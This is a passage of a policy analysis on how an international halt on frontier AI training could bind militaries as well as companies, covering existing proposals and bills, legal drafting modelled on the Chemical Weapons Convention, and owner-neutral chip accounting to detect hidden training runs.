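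The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has proposed a conditional treaty under which developers above a computation threshold would undergo audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty could stop a military project only if the auditors knew about the project and had authority to enter the laboratory.

In a short public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, signatories including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public strongly supports doing so. A ban on all development would naturally include military development. But the signatories were stating an aim, and many people could sign because the statement left the difficult terms open.

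### Two American bills

Bernie Sanders has sponsored two bills that would slow AI development in the United States. The first, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centres. Training on existing machines could continue. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have either high-powered server racks or liquid cooling.

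The bill neither mentions nor exempts government and military facilities. Read literally, it would stop work on a new server hall at an army base, and on the Energy Department's Solstice system if that was still under construction. The reporting rules suggest that Sanders had private owners in mind. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's energy use, wages and finances, with a certificate that it had received no federal, state or local subsidies. A federal laboratory could hardly sign that certificate, and the bill has no exception for classified sites. The secretary could enforce the moratorium with subpoenas and inspections, but his department owns El Capitan and ordered Solstice. If he halted a military project, the president could overrule him and leave the courts to decide what Congress had meant.

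Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the second bill on 3 September in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set up rules and a review process. The ban would also cover systems that can overthrow governments or resist shutdown, which "no person or entity" could develop or deploy, according to the announcement.

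It is unclear whether that phrase covers federal agencies. American courts presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the Supreme Court applied this presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader and could include an agency, particularly if the bill defined it that way.

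The bill's penalties suit companies better than government departments. Entities would face a "corporate death penalty", which cannot sensibly apply to the Pentagon. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, which could in principle apply to an official. The new regulator would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. It would have cabinet rank, which would make its head the defence secretary's equal but would not give it power over the Pentagon. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Other governments would want to know whether the bill covered the Pentagon before they agreed to restrict their own militaries.

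### Appeals addressed to companies

The best-known early appeal, the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" of March 2023, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, which is the only role the letter gives them. Treating governments only as enforcers was reasonable for a six-month pause in 2023, when no government was near the frontier, but a pause of ten years or more would give a government time to build its own program.

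"Pacing the Frontier," a petition signed by employees, proposes no binding limits on companies or militaries, and Amodei rejected a halt. So neither the petition nor his September essay offers terms for stopping a military program.

The table lists the treaty drafts first, then the general bans, the two bills and the appeals to companies.

| Proposal | Date | Whom it binds | Exceptions | Checks on military sites |
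|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025, later revised | Each state and every entity in its jurisdiction | Authorised activities; existing models stay in use | Continuous, with less physical access at sensitive sites; the United States and China can block challenge inspections |
| Miotti | 2023 | States, for "civilian or military" systems | None for defence | Self-reporting; inspection rules left to later talks |
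| *A Narrow Path* | 2024 | "Anyone" | Aimed at the most powerful models | National agencies and a treaty |
| PauseAI | October 2024 | All UN members | Narrow models; models with guaranteed safety | General inspections; no separate military rule |
| Existential Risk Observatory treaty | 2025 | Developers above a computation threshold | Training continues unless risks become unacceptable | Audits overseen by AI safety institutes |
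| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | Nobody by name | None | None |
| U.S. Senate data centre bill | March 2026 | Anyone building or upgrading AI data centres; government sites neither named nor exempted | None | Energy Department inspections; no separate military rule |
| Sanders and Casar bill, as announced by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office | September 2026 | Any "person or entity"; position of federal agencies unclear | Pause ends once a regulator has rules in place | Monitoring by a new federal agency |
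| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" | March 2023 | AI laboratories | Systems no more powerful than GPT-4 | None specified |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Nobody; asks for tools | Not applicable | None specified |
| Amodei's essay | September 2026 | Companies, through a slower pace | Training continues | Not applicable, since he rejects a halt |

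## What happens if a halt binds only commercial developers?

A commercial-only halt would stop almost all publicly known frontier training, because companies do it. It would also be the easiest version to run. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, so regulators there could add a limit to an existing reporting duty. Inspectors would need access to company data centres but not to military bases. Defence ministries would have less reason to fight such a treaty, and governments could probably finish negotiating it sooner.

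Recent agreements give a little support to the idea that AI rules are quicker to agree when they leave out militaries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a convention on AI that excludes national defence in May 2024, less than two and a half years after its preparatory committee finished work. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States and Japan, joined the talks. American AI companies promised to move faster still in a voluntary accord they signed with Trump at the end of September 2026. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). But neither agreement requires anyone to stop training, which is the hard part of a halt.

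Some people might even welcome AI development shifting to governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build human-level AI, though he thought this unlikely on the current path, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Two or three state projects would be fewer parties to bargain with than a dozen companies. They would not necessarily be more careful, since Hegseth told the Pentagon in his memorandum to put speed ahead of perfect alignment.

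### Finishing a run under a defence contract

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100-equivalents and is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the halt begins. At the rate used earlier, the second half would take about 72 days. The company would have a strong commercial reason to look for a lawful way to finish.

The simplest way around such a halt is for the defence ministry to order the model from a company. If the halt exempts defence work no matter who does it, the ministry needs only money and ordinary procurement law, and the company's staff could complete the training run on the company's own machines. Claude Gov is a precedent for such a product. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* describes it as a version of Claude that Anthropic fine-tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions. A ministry that wanted a better version could argue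 that it first needed a better base model, and pay for the pre-training too.

If a company kept training under a military contract, outsiders might see a contract notice, or nothing if the contract was classified. The data centre would draw as much power as before. Inspectors who came to confirm that the company had stopped could find computers still running in a hall they had no right to enter. Exempting militaries keeps inspectors out of military sites, but that is much less of an advantage if a contract can turn a commercial site into a military one.

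Companies would probably lobby for defence contracts, because they would have no other customers for new frontier models. They already wanted government work in August 2026, when they pitched ideas to the White House to keep federal contracts flowing (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

### Leasing or requisitioning chips

A ministry with its own engineers could instead lease the chips. This again takes only a contract, and the chips can stay where they are. A listed company might report the income without naming the customer.

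If the company refused, the American government could try to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. Officials threatened Anthropic with it in February 2026, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). An order for computing time fits the act fairly well because it resembles past orders for scarce goods. The government would have to pay, and the act does not typically let it seize a company, as Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* explains. A rarely used section of the Military Selective Service Act goes further and lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress had factories in mind, so courts would have to decide whether a data centre qualifies.

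Outsiders would learn of a requisition if the company sued, but a company might prefer to give in quietly. Governments can also apply pressure without requisitioning anything. The Pentagon's Emil Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that did not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). He also helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority of its own (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but a company that sells abroad would still have to take a threat of export controls seriously.

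### Moving staff and weights

Engineers can resign from a company and join a ministry, and no democracy is likely to forbid this. They may not have to resign. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers. Outsiders might notice a wave of departures from a company, but they would have trouble finding out what the engineers did next.

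A transfer of weights would be very hard to detect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The company could license or sell the file under ordinary contract law. It is less clear whether a government could compel the transfer. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no president had used the Defense Production Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. The Biden administration invoked the act for AI in 2023, but mainly to obtain safety test results and other information.

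The halt would give the ministry a reason to want the weights. According to Mondaq, developers build a model's restrictions into it through training, so removing them produces a fundamentally different system. A ministry that wanted a model without those restrictions would therefore have to train the existing one further. The halt would prevent the company from doing this for its ordinary customers, but the ministry could do it for itself.

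### Nationalising the company

Nationalisation would bring the chips, weights and most of the staff under state control at once. In the United States it would almost certainly need an act of Congress and compensation for the owners. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. Outsiders would see the law pass and the shares change hands, but they would then lose access to the company's accounts and perhaps its research.

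Government takeover of AI companies has support both from people who want to restrain AI and from people who want to use it as a weapon. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriating the companies because he considers the enterprise deeply dangerous. If a halt bound only commercial developers, however, expropriation could free a company from the limit on training, since the state would then own it. To prevent this, drafters would have to specify that a company once bound by the halt stays bound, whoever owns it.

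Negotiators would have to decide what "commercial" means in China, where state-owned firms sell AI to ordinary customers and also win military contracts. If state ownership were enough for an exemption, Beijing could exempt a developer by buying a controlling share. If state-owned firms were covered, China would have to accept limits on part of its state sector, while the United States, which has few state-owned companies, would face almost no equivalent limits.

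### The defence exclusions in European law

Drafters could copy an exemption from the EU's AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed other paragraphs of Article 2 in July 2026 but not this one.

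The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, already excluded exclusively military systems, and member states pushed for wider exemptions. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, adopted a position in November 2022 that exempted the military, defence and national security. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes these exemptions to "the will of a number of Member States". For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of an ambassadors' meeting that month, at which France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later backed the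 French position. The dispute was largely about police surveillance, so it is weak evidence of how hard these governments would fight for a right to train frontier models.

*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives two reasons for excluding defence, which are that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. A training halt would itself be international law, so a government could defend the exclusion and still accept a halt that bound its military.

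The act applies to systems that a company sells for both defence and civil purposes, and to military systems later put to civil use. It does not apply to an army's use of a civil system. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, concludes that suppliers to both markets would need at least two versions, one compliant and one not. She doubts that a purely military version would be profitable. That is plausible in normal times, but during a halt the company could not train a new civil version.

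These rules suit finished products, because regulators can see how people use them. Under a halt, regulators would have to classify a training run before the model exists, when "exclusively" can only refer to what the company and the ministry say they intend. The company in the example could declare its run purely military, finish it, and keep the model for release after the halt. Regulators could forbid the civil release, but only after the company had trained the model.

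Drafters could borrow a stricter rule from European case law. In a 2020 ruling on telecoms data, the EU's Court of Justice held that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, without involving private firms, as Vogiatzoglou recounts. A halt with that exception would block the defence contract and probably most leases, because company staff usually keep leased machines running. It would not block nationalisation or the transfer of weights. Governments disliked the ruling. In 2021 they tried to write a broader exception into a planned privacy law, and almost the same words ended up in the AI Act.

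The Council of Europe's convention has a broader defence exclusion. Article 3 places "matters relating to national defence" outside its scope. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took this wording from the Council's 1949 founding statute, so no state had to negotiate for it. A separate paragraph lets states exclude activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, as long as those activities respect international law. Vogiatzoglou traces this paragraph to governments' wish for more discretion in security matters.

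For systems with both national security and other uses, the convention covers only the other uses. That can work for a camera network that serves both traffic police and an intelligence agency, because the two uses are separable. But the pre-training of a general model has no separate military and civil parts, since the same operations produce both kinds of ability.

The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, as the European Commission (2025) restated. It therefore would not cover most of a company's training before release either, which weakens the claim that a commercial-only halt fits existing regulation. The EU's reporting duty is a useful start, but most rules in these two instruments apply to the release and use of AI, so a halt would need new rules on training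 even for companies.

### Would state programs be too weak to matter?

A halt that binds only commercial developers might still slow progress if governments lack the people and data to continue training. Governments lack both today, but by the earlier estimates, a state that took over a willing company's program could resume training within a few months.

A lack of hardware would not delay the United States for long. Once finished, the Energy Department's Solstice system, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed, could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two months, as much as the company's entire run in the example.

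The shortage of data is only a limited obstacle for governments. Much of the text that companies train on comes from the public web, and intelligence agencies hold material that no company has. Companies also have valuable records of how people use their models and examples they paid experts to write, but a ministry could use existing models to produce practice problems and grade the answers.

Existing models can also replace some missing staff. Scher and colleagues note that major technology companies claimed in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. A ministry would still need people who have managed very large training runs, though probably fewer each year.

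Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China halted without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would take the lead in perhaps a couple of years. The US or Chinese defence ministry would start far closer to the frontier than that country, and would have the leading developers under its own jurisdiction.

The reply therefore holds only if the halt is short, no state already has a serious program, and the treaty stops weights, chips and whole companies from passing to the state. A six-month halt could plausibly meet these conditions. Over ten years, states would have time to train their own engineers, and the delay would matter little. The delay would also be longer for some states than for others, because governments differ in how easily they can commandeer a company.

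### Would it be a first step?

Supporters could accept all this and still want to start with companies, arguing that a partial halt is easier to extend than a comprehensive one is to create. The nuclear test ban is a fair precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where checking was harder. They declared that they wanted to end all tests, but a comprehensive ban didn't open for signature until 33 years later and has still not entered into force. In the meantime the United States carried out more tests underground than it had in total before 1963. The partial ban was still worth having because it reduced fallout, but that health benefit didn't depend on stopping weapons development, whereas a training halt exists to stop development.

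Exempt programs also tend to gain defenders. After a few years of a commercial-only halt, the state programs would have staff, budgets and contractors, and the companies would depend on them for income. The European exclusions have not shrunk. The 2026 amendments left the AI Act's exclusion unchanged, and the Council of Europe has had its defence clause since 1949.

For a commercial-only halt to lead to limits on governments, the treaty would have to provide for them from the start. It could freeze state programs at their current size, register state-owned chips from the beginning and set a date on which the limits extend to governments unless the parties agree otherwise. In the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch, by contrast, armed forces would probably take part from the early disclosures onwards. The freeze and register would make a commercial-only halt less appealing, because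 defence ministries would have to reveal what they own. Without the freeze and register, a government could refuse the extension when the date came, by which time it might have the most capable model in the world.

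## How would a halt be written so that it binds governments too?

Binding a government to a halt requires both a treaty, which creates duties between states, and a domestic law in each state that its own courts and officials will apply. A gap in either could let a defence ministry continue training AI. The most useful model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, because it had to bind armed forces as well as chemical companies.

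### Banning the act

If a halt provided that "no AI developer shall train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP", it would ban a class of actors, and people could argue about who counts as a developer. The ministry in the earlier example could call itself a customer, and its contractor could claim only to rent out machines. Something similar happened in the United States in the 1980s. Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and other agencies involved in intelligence from spending money to support the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Staff of the National Security Council kept the contras supplied anyway, and a government lawyer advised that the ban did not cover the council.

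If the treaty bans the act instead, the main question is whether a training run passed the limit. The text must still name somebody who answers for a breach, which "no training run shall exceed 10^24 FLOP" does not do. The chemical convention puts the duty on the state. Under Article I, which Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act (2018) reproduces, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce or use chemical weapons. Article VII, as given on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, deals with everyone else. Each member must forbid people and organisations under its jurisdiction to do what the state itself may not do, and must back the ban with criminal law. It must also not permit such activity "in any place under its control", which would cover a leased base overseas. A halt could borrow the structure:

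> Each Party undertakes never under any circumstances to conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP. It shall make such runs a crime for every person and organisation under its jurisdiction, and shall not permit them in any place it controls.

The phrase "never under any circumstances" matters because international law excuses some breaches. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out these excuses in its articles on state responsibility. A state may plead necessity if breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". It may also, within limits, break an obligation towards a state that has wronged it, as a countermeasure. A government that suspected a rival of secret training would probably use one of these excuses. The articles allow a treaty to rule out necessity, so drafters could add: "No Party may invoke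 necessity, or another Party's breach, to justify a prohibited run." Some governments would refuse to give up the right to respond to cheating with training of their own, and for them the treaty might need a procedure for suspending the limit openly.

### Whose training run is it?

The International Law Commission's articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them to decide which acts count as a state's own. Under Article 4, these include the conduct of all the state's organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence agencies, whatever their function and whether they belong to central or local government. According to the commission's commentary, a state cannot avoid responsibility by denying a body official status under its own law. China therefore could not disown a military training run on the grounds that its army formally answers to the Communist Party. Under Article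 7, a state remains responsible even if a unit disobeyed orders.

A country's treaty commitments also cover its state and local governments. In the *LaGrand* case, the International Court of Justice held that the governor of Arizona had to act in conformity with the United States' international commitments. Some treaties contain a "federal clause" that relaxes this rule. A halt should not have one, because American state universities and Chinese local governments both support large computing centres.

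Contractors are harder to cover. Article 5 attributes a private firm's conduct to the state only when the law gives the firm governmental powers, as with private prison guards, and training a model is hardly such a power. Article 8 is more useful because it covers anyone acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contract for a specified model would normally count as an instruction, but a grant and a loan of chips might not. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contras, the International Court of Justice held that the contras' general dependence on American support did not make all their acts attributable to the United States. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test, but even that required more than "mere financing and equipping". A ministry could therefore fund a friendly laboratory's training run, supply the chips, and deny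 that the run was its own.

Drafters can replace these tests, because Article 55 gives way to special rules in a treaty, as *Special Rules of Attribution* explains. A suitable rule would be:

> A training run counts as the act of every Party that ordered it or knowingly supplied money, chips, data or staff for it.

The word "knowingly" protects a government whose ordinary research grant ends up in a forbidden project.

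State-owned firms create a similar gap. According to the Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* (state-owned enterprises), a firm's acts count as the state's only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation; ownership or general control isn't enough. If a state-owned Chinese telecoms company trained a model for its own customers, Beijing could plausibly say that the company had acted alone. China would still have a duty not to permit the run, but governments often argue that such duties require only reasonable efforts. To close the gap, the treaty could adopt the OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise, which covers any enterprise that a state owns or controls, and treat all training runs by such enterprises as the state's own. A government would then gain no freedom to train by nationalising a developer.

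Private contractors run most of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, on sites the department owns. A contractor might claim to be part of the government to avoid a law aimed at companies, or claim to be a private company to avoid a law aimed at agencies. The treaty's phrase about places a state controls prevents this internationally, and the domestic law should also name the operators of government sites.

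### Allied hosts and divided work

Suppose the ministry ships its 10,000 chips to a base in an allied country. If its own personnel run them, the training is still an act of the ministry's state. In its commentary, the commission takes the same view of troops abroad who stay under their own government's authority. If the ally's staff run the chips, responsibility depends on who is in charge. According to the United Nations text of the commentary, a state that directs and controls another's breach is responsible for the whole act, but one that merely assists is responsible only to the extent of its help.

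Both rules assume that the host is itself breaking an obligation. An ally that never joined the halt breaks none by training a model, so a member could help it without sharing in any breach. The chemical convention avoids this problem by forbidding members to assist "anyone" in banned activity. The treaty draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a comparable ban on funding, procuring or hosting forbidden research, but its article on training runs has no equivalent. A halt could extend the ban:

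> No Party shall fund, host, supply, staff or otherwise assist a prohibited training run by anyone, anywhere.

The chemical convention also requires members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals abroad. Botswana's act covers permanent residents too. A similar rule in a halt agreement would cover an engineer who went to work at a data centre in a country outside the agreement.

Governments could also divide the work. Eleven states could each perform just over 9 × 10^23 FLOP of the ministry's 10^25 run and all stay below the limit. The commission's Article 15 treats a series of acts as one breach if the rule defines them "in aggregate as wrongful", but it deals with a series by a single state. The treaty would have to add up the pieces itself:

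> All computation that contributes to a model's weights after this agreement takes effect counts as one run, no matter who performs it or where. Every Party that knowingly contributes is responsible for the total.

Without the words "after this agreement takes effect", a small adjustment to a large existing model would break the limit. Drafters would still need a separate cap for post-training.

### What the domestic law must contain

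A treaty can oblige the United States not to train a model without creating any American law that a court could enforce against the Pentagon. A statute that bars "any person" from training one probably wouldn't solve this, because courts presume that "person" excludes the government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail* when it held that the Postal Service could not challenge a patent before the Patent Office. Overcoming the presumption requires "some affirmative showing of statutory intent to the contrary", according to Jones Day's *Federal Agencies May Not Challenge Patents in AIA Post-Issuance Proceedings* (2019).

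The Postal Service argued that other parts of the patent law plainly covered the government. Justice Sotomayor answered that "the mere existence of some government-inclusive references" was not enough, as Courthouse News quotes her. So Congress could not rely on a few mentions of federal agencies elsewhere in a halt statute. It would need a definition such as this:

> "Person" includes every department, agency and instrumentality of the United States, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and anyone who operates a facility for them. This Act applies to them notwithstanding any other law.

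Article VII of the chemical convention requires each country to pass laws that bind "natural and legal persons", but leaves each country to decide whether those laws also cover its government. The American implementing statute defines "person" to include companies, US states and foreign governments, but does not name the federal government. Some other members' laws cover the government explicitly. Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* and New Zealand's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1996* each include the provision that the act "binds the Crown", meaning the government, and Botswana's act "binds the State".

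Congress could also use its control of federal spending, with a clause such as "No federal funds may be used for a training run above 10^24 FLOP." This clause would apply to agencies directly, so the meaning of "person" would hardly matter. Agencies might still get around it by using money from other sources. After Congress cut off funds for the Nicaraguan contras in the 1980s, Reagan administration officials kept them supplied using money from foreign donors and secret arms sales to Iran.

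Members of the chemical convention must also tell its organisation what laws they have passed. Many were slow to pass any, and in 2003, six years after the convention took effect, members agreed to draw up a plan of action. States could not take that long if a halt began after a trigger. Its drafters could require each state to pass its law before joining, and the limit would take effect only when the trigger occurs.

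### Who could be punished?

Under the commission's articles, a state that breaks an obligation must stop, offer assurances against repetition if circumstances require them, and make full reparation. If a government trained a forbidden model, paying compensation would be a poor remedy because the government would still have the model. The treaty could require it to destroy the weights in front of inspectors, but nobody could rule out that an official had kept a copy.

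Criminal law has to reach individuals. Britain's chemical weapons act does this by separating the government from its staff. The Crown cannot commit the crime, although a court may declare its conduct unlawful if someone with an interest applies. Public servants face the same rules as everyone else, and a person who breaks the main prohibition can receive life imprisonment. Botswana's act removes a likely defence. An accused person cannot plead official capacity or a superior's orders if they knew, or ought to have known, that they were breaking the law. For contractors, the Government of Grenada's *Act No. 37 of 2013 Chemical Weapons Bill* (2013) makes those in charge of an offending company guilty as well. A halt statute could combine these rules:

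> Any official or contractor who orders, approves or knowingly takes part in a prohibited run commits an offence. Orders from a superior are no defence.

The word "knowingly" matters here too, because an engineer on a secret project may see only part of the run and not know its total size.

But prosecutors often answer to the government that ordered the training run, and an American president can pardon federal crimes. Court declarations are little help if nobody outside the program knows it exists. The statute could let an independent commissioner apply to the court, and allow prosecutions many years later, after a change of government. The notes to the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest exploring whether deliberate development of superintelligence should become a crime against humanity. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the International Criminal Court, however,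 so the court would have trouble prosecuting their officials.

### Finding out about a secret run

Punishment depends on somebody reporting the violation. Botswana requires anyone who finds a suspected chemical weapon to notify the authorities at once, and those who fail to do so face a fine, up to three months in prison, or both. A member of the public is unlikely to stumble on a training run, so a halt would have to put this duty on people who work with the machines:

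> Anyone who operates, supplies or audits an AI data centre and has reason to suspect a prohibited run shall report it to the national authority within three days, even if information about the run is classified.

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires the state to halt any forbidden training run it discovers and report it to the international agency.

The national authority needs some independence from the ministries it monitors. Botswana's authority has a board that includes nominees from the defence force and the intelligence service, and a minister can give the board binding directions. Such a board might well hear about a military program, but it would find it hard to stop one.

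Whistleblowers need another way to report violations. The protections in that draft would also cover their relatives and close associates, void confidentiality agreements that restrict reporting, and make mistreating a whistleblower a treaty violation in itself. Defence ministries would object less if officials first had to tell a security-cleared inspector in their own country, and could go to the treaty body only if the inspector failed to act. The inspector's deadline would have to be short. The ministry in the example could finish its 10^25 run in 30 days, so a week would be safer.

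Legislators can ask about programs that never reach a court. In the United States, the defence secretary reports on the most secret military programs to congressional committees, but can waive the full report for some of them and inform only a few senior members. A halt statute could remove this discretion:

> The Secretary shall report every training run above 10^22 FLOP to the full defence and intelligence committees, and may not waive this duty.

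The committees would also need technical staff with security clearances, since few legislators could tell from a briefing whether a project had split one large training run into several small ones. Such oversight would do little to reassure a foreign rival. China's legislature does not act as an independent check on the army, and Beijing would have no reason to trust what an American general told senators in a closed hearing.

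## How can AI chips be counted whoever owns them?

A foreign government needs evidence that doesn't depend on another country's courts and committees, and a count of AI chips could supply some of it. Owner-neutral chip accounting records every AI chip under a state's jurisdiction by the same rules, whether a company, a ministry or an army holds it. Accountants then compare the recorded total with the number of chips that factories have made. The difference is the number of missing chips, from which anyone can work out how large a training run those chips could support.

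In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend both tracking chips and searching for secret data centres, but they expect tracking chips to be more reliable. Secret sites may be hard to find, and better methods of distributed training could let many small sites train one model together. Few firms make the chips, so the chip supply chain is easier to watch.

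### The balance

The central equation is a subtraction:

unaccounted stock = chips produced − chips certified destroyed − chips declared

Suppose factories have made an estimated 1,000,000 chips, inspectors have certified the destruction of 50,000, and owners have declared 930,000. That leaves 20,000 unaccounted for. Those chips may be in a secret cluster or a scrapyard, or they may never have existed because the production estimate was too high.

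An AI chip passes through several kinds of factory, so inspectors can estimate production at several points. A fabrication plant, or fab, etches the logic die that does the arithmetic. Other plants make stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging plant joins dies and stacks into one unit. Nvidia's B200 carries eight memory stacks, so eight million stacks can't yield more than a million B200s. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, found that packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited production in 2025. Counting packages or memory would therefore have given a tighter ceiling that year than counting dies. Inspectors would also have to look for spare dies in storage, since someone could package them later.

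The maker of each finished chip then needs to record its serial number and buyer, and every later owner needs to report a sale or a move. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples rather than read every invoice. Tracking is easier because a few buyers dominate the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

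Owners register their clusters with a national authority, which shares the entries with the other parties. A chip stays on the register until an inspector has matched its serial number and watched it being destroyed. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use in an unmonitored facility.

The chip types in the register matter because some chips have much more computing power than others. In the first quarter of 2024 Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, a weakened chip it designed to comply with American export controls. On Epoch AI's figures, they had the combined power of only 21,000 H100s.

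For a single country, accountants must also add imports and subtract exports. The world balance is simpler, because a smuggled chip still counts as produced, and the gap shrinks once its holder declares it. But a gap in the world balance doesn't show which country has the missing chips.

### Lessons from nuclear accounting

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has used a similar balance for decades. For each plant and period:

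material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Even when nothing has been diverted, the records of a plant that handles plutonium in bulk rarely match its measurements exactly, because nobody can perfectly measure what is in its pipes, powders and waste. The agency therefore checks whether the gap is larger than measurement error would explain. Chips are easier to count because they are separate objects, so a data centre that has registered 10,000 of them should be able to show 10,000. Most of the error would come from old sales records, estimates of factory output and chips that disappeared before anyone began counting. A negative gap would also be useful evidence, because if states declare more chips than the factories supposedly made, somebody has underestimated production or missed a factory.

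Accounts of military stocks can be badly wrong without outside inspection. In 1996 the US Department of Energy published its plutonium accounts for the previous half-century. The United States had acquired 111.4 tonnes, and the books differed from the measured stock by 2.8 tonnes, or 2.5 per cent. That is 350 times the 8 kilograms that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. There is little reason to suspect theft, since early measurements and records were poor, but a rival government would have had to take that explanation on trust.

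### How much training could a gap hide?

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a coarse number format that major developers now use in training. At 50 per cent of that peak, it delivers about 10^15 FLOP per second. The earlier examples assumed 16-bit arithmetic and a rate two and a half times lower, but verifiers should plan for the higher rate because a competent cheat could achieve it.

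At the faster rate, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP (10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) seconds). That is presumably why Scher and colleagues let anyone keep up to 16 outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 10,000 would reach 10^26 FLOP in just under four months. The defence ministry with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish its 10^25 FLOP run in under 12 days.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and the accounts are off by 2 per cent. Accountants in most industries would accept that margin, but here it amounts to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

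The real stock was probably about that size at the end of 2025, and has grown a lot since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to 8 January 2026. A later blog post that uses Epoch's data, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts sales since 2022 at 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) equated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents with roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million.

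For a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, rather than the illustrative 20 million, a 2 per cent error is 440,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two and a half days. Epoch AI also found that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, the stock would have reached roughly 40 million by the end of September 2026. A 2 per cent error would then be 800,000, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 35 hours.

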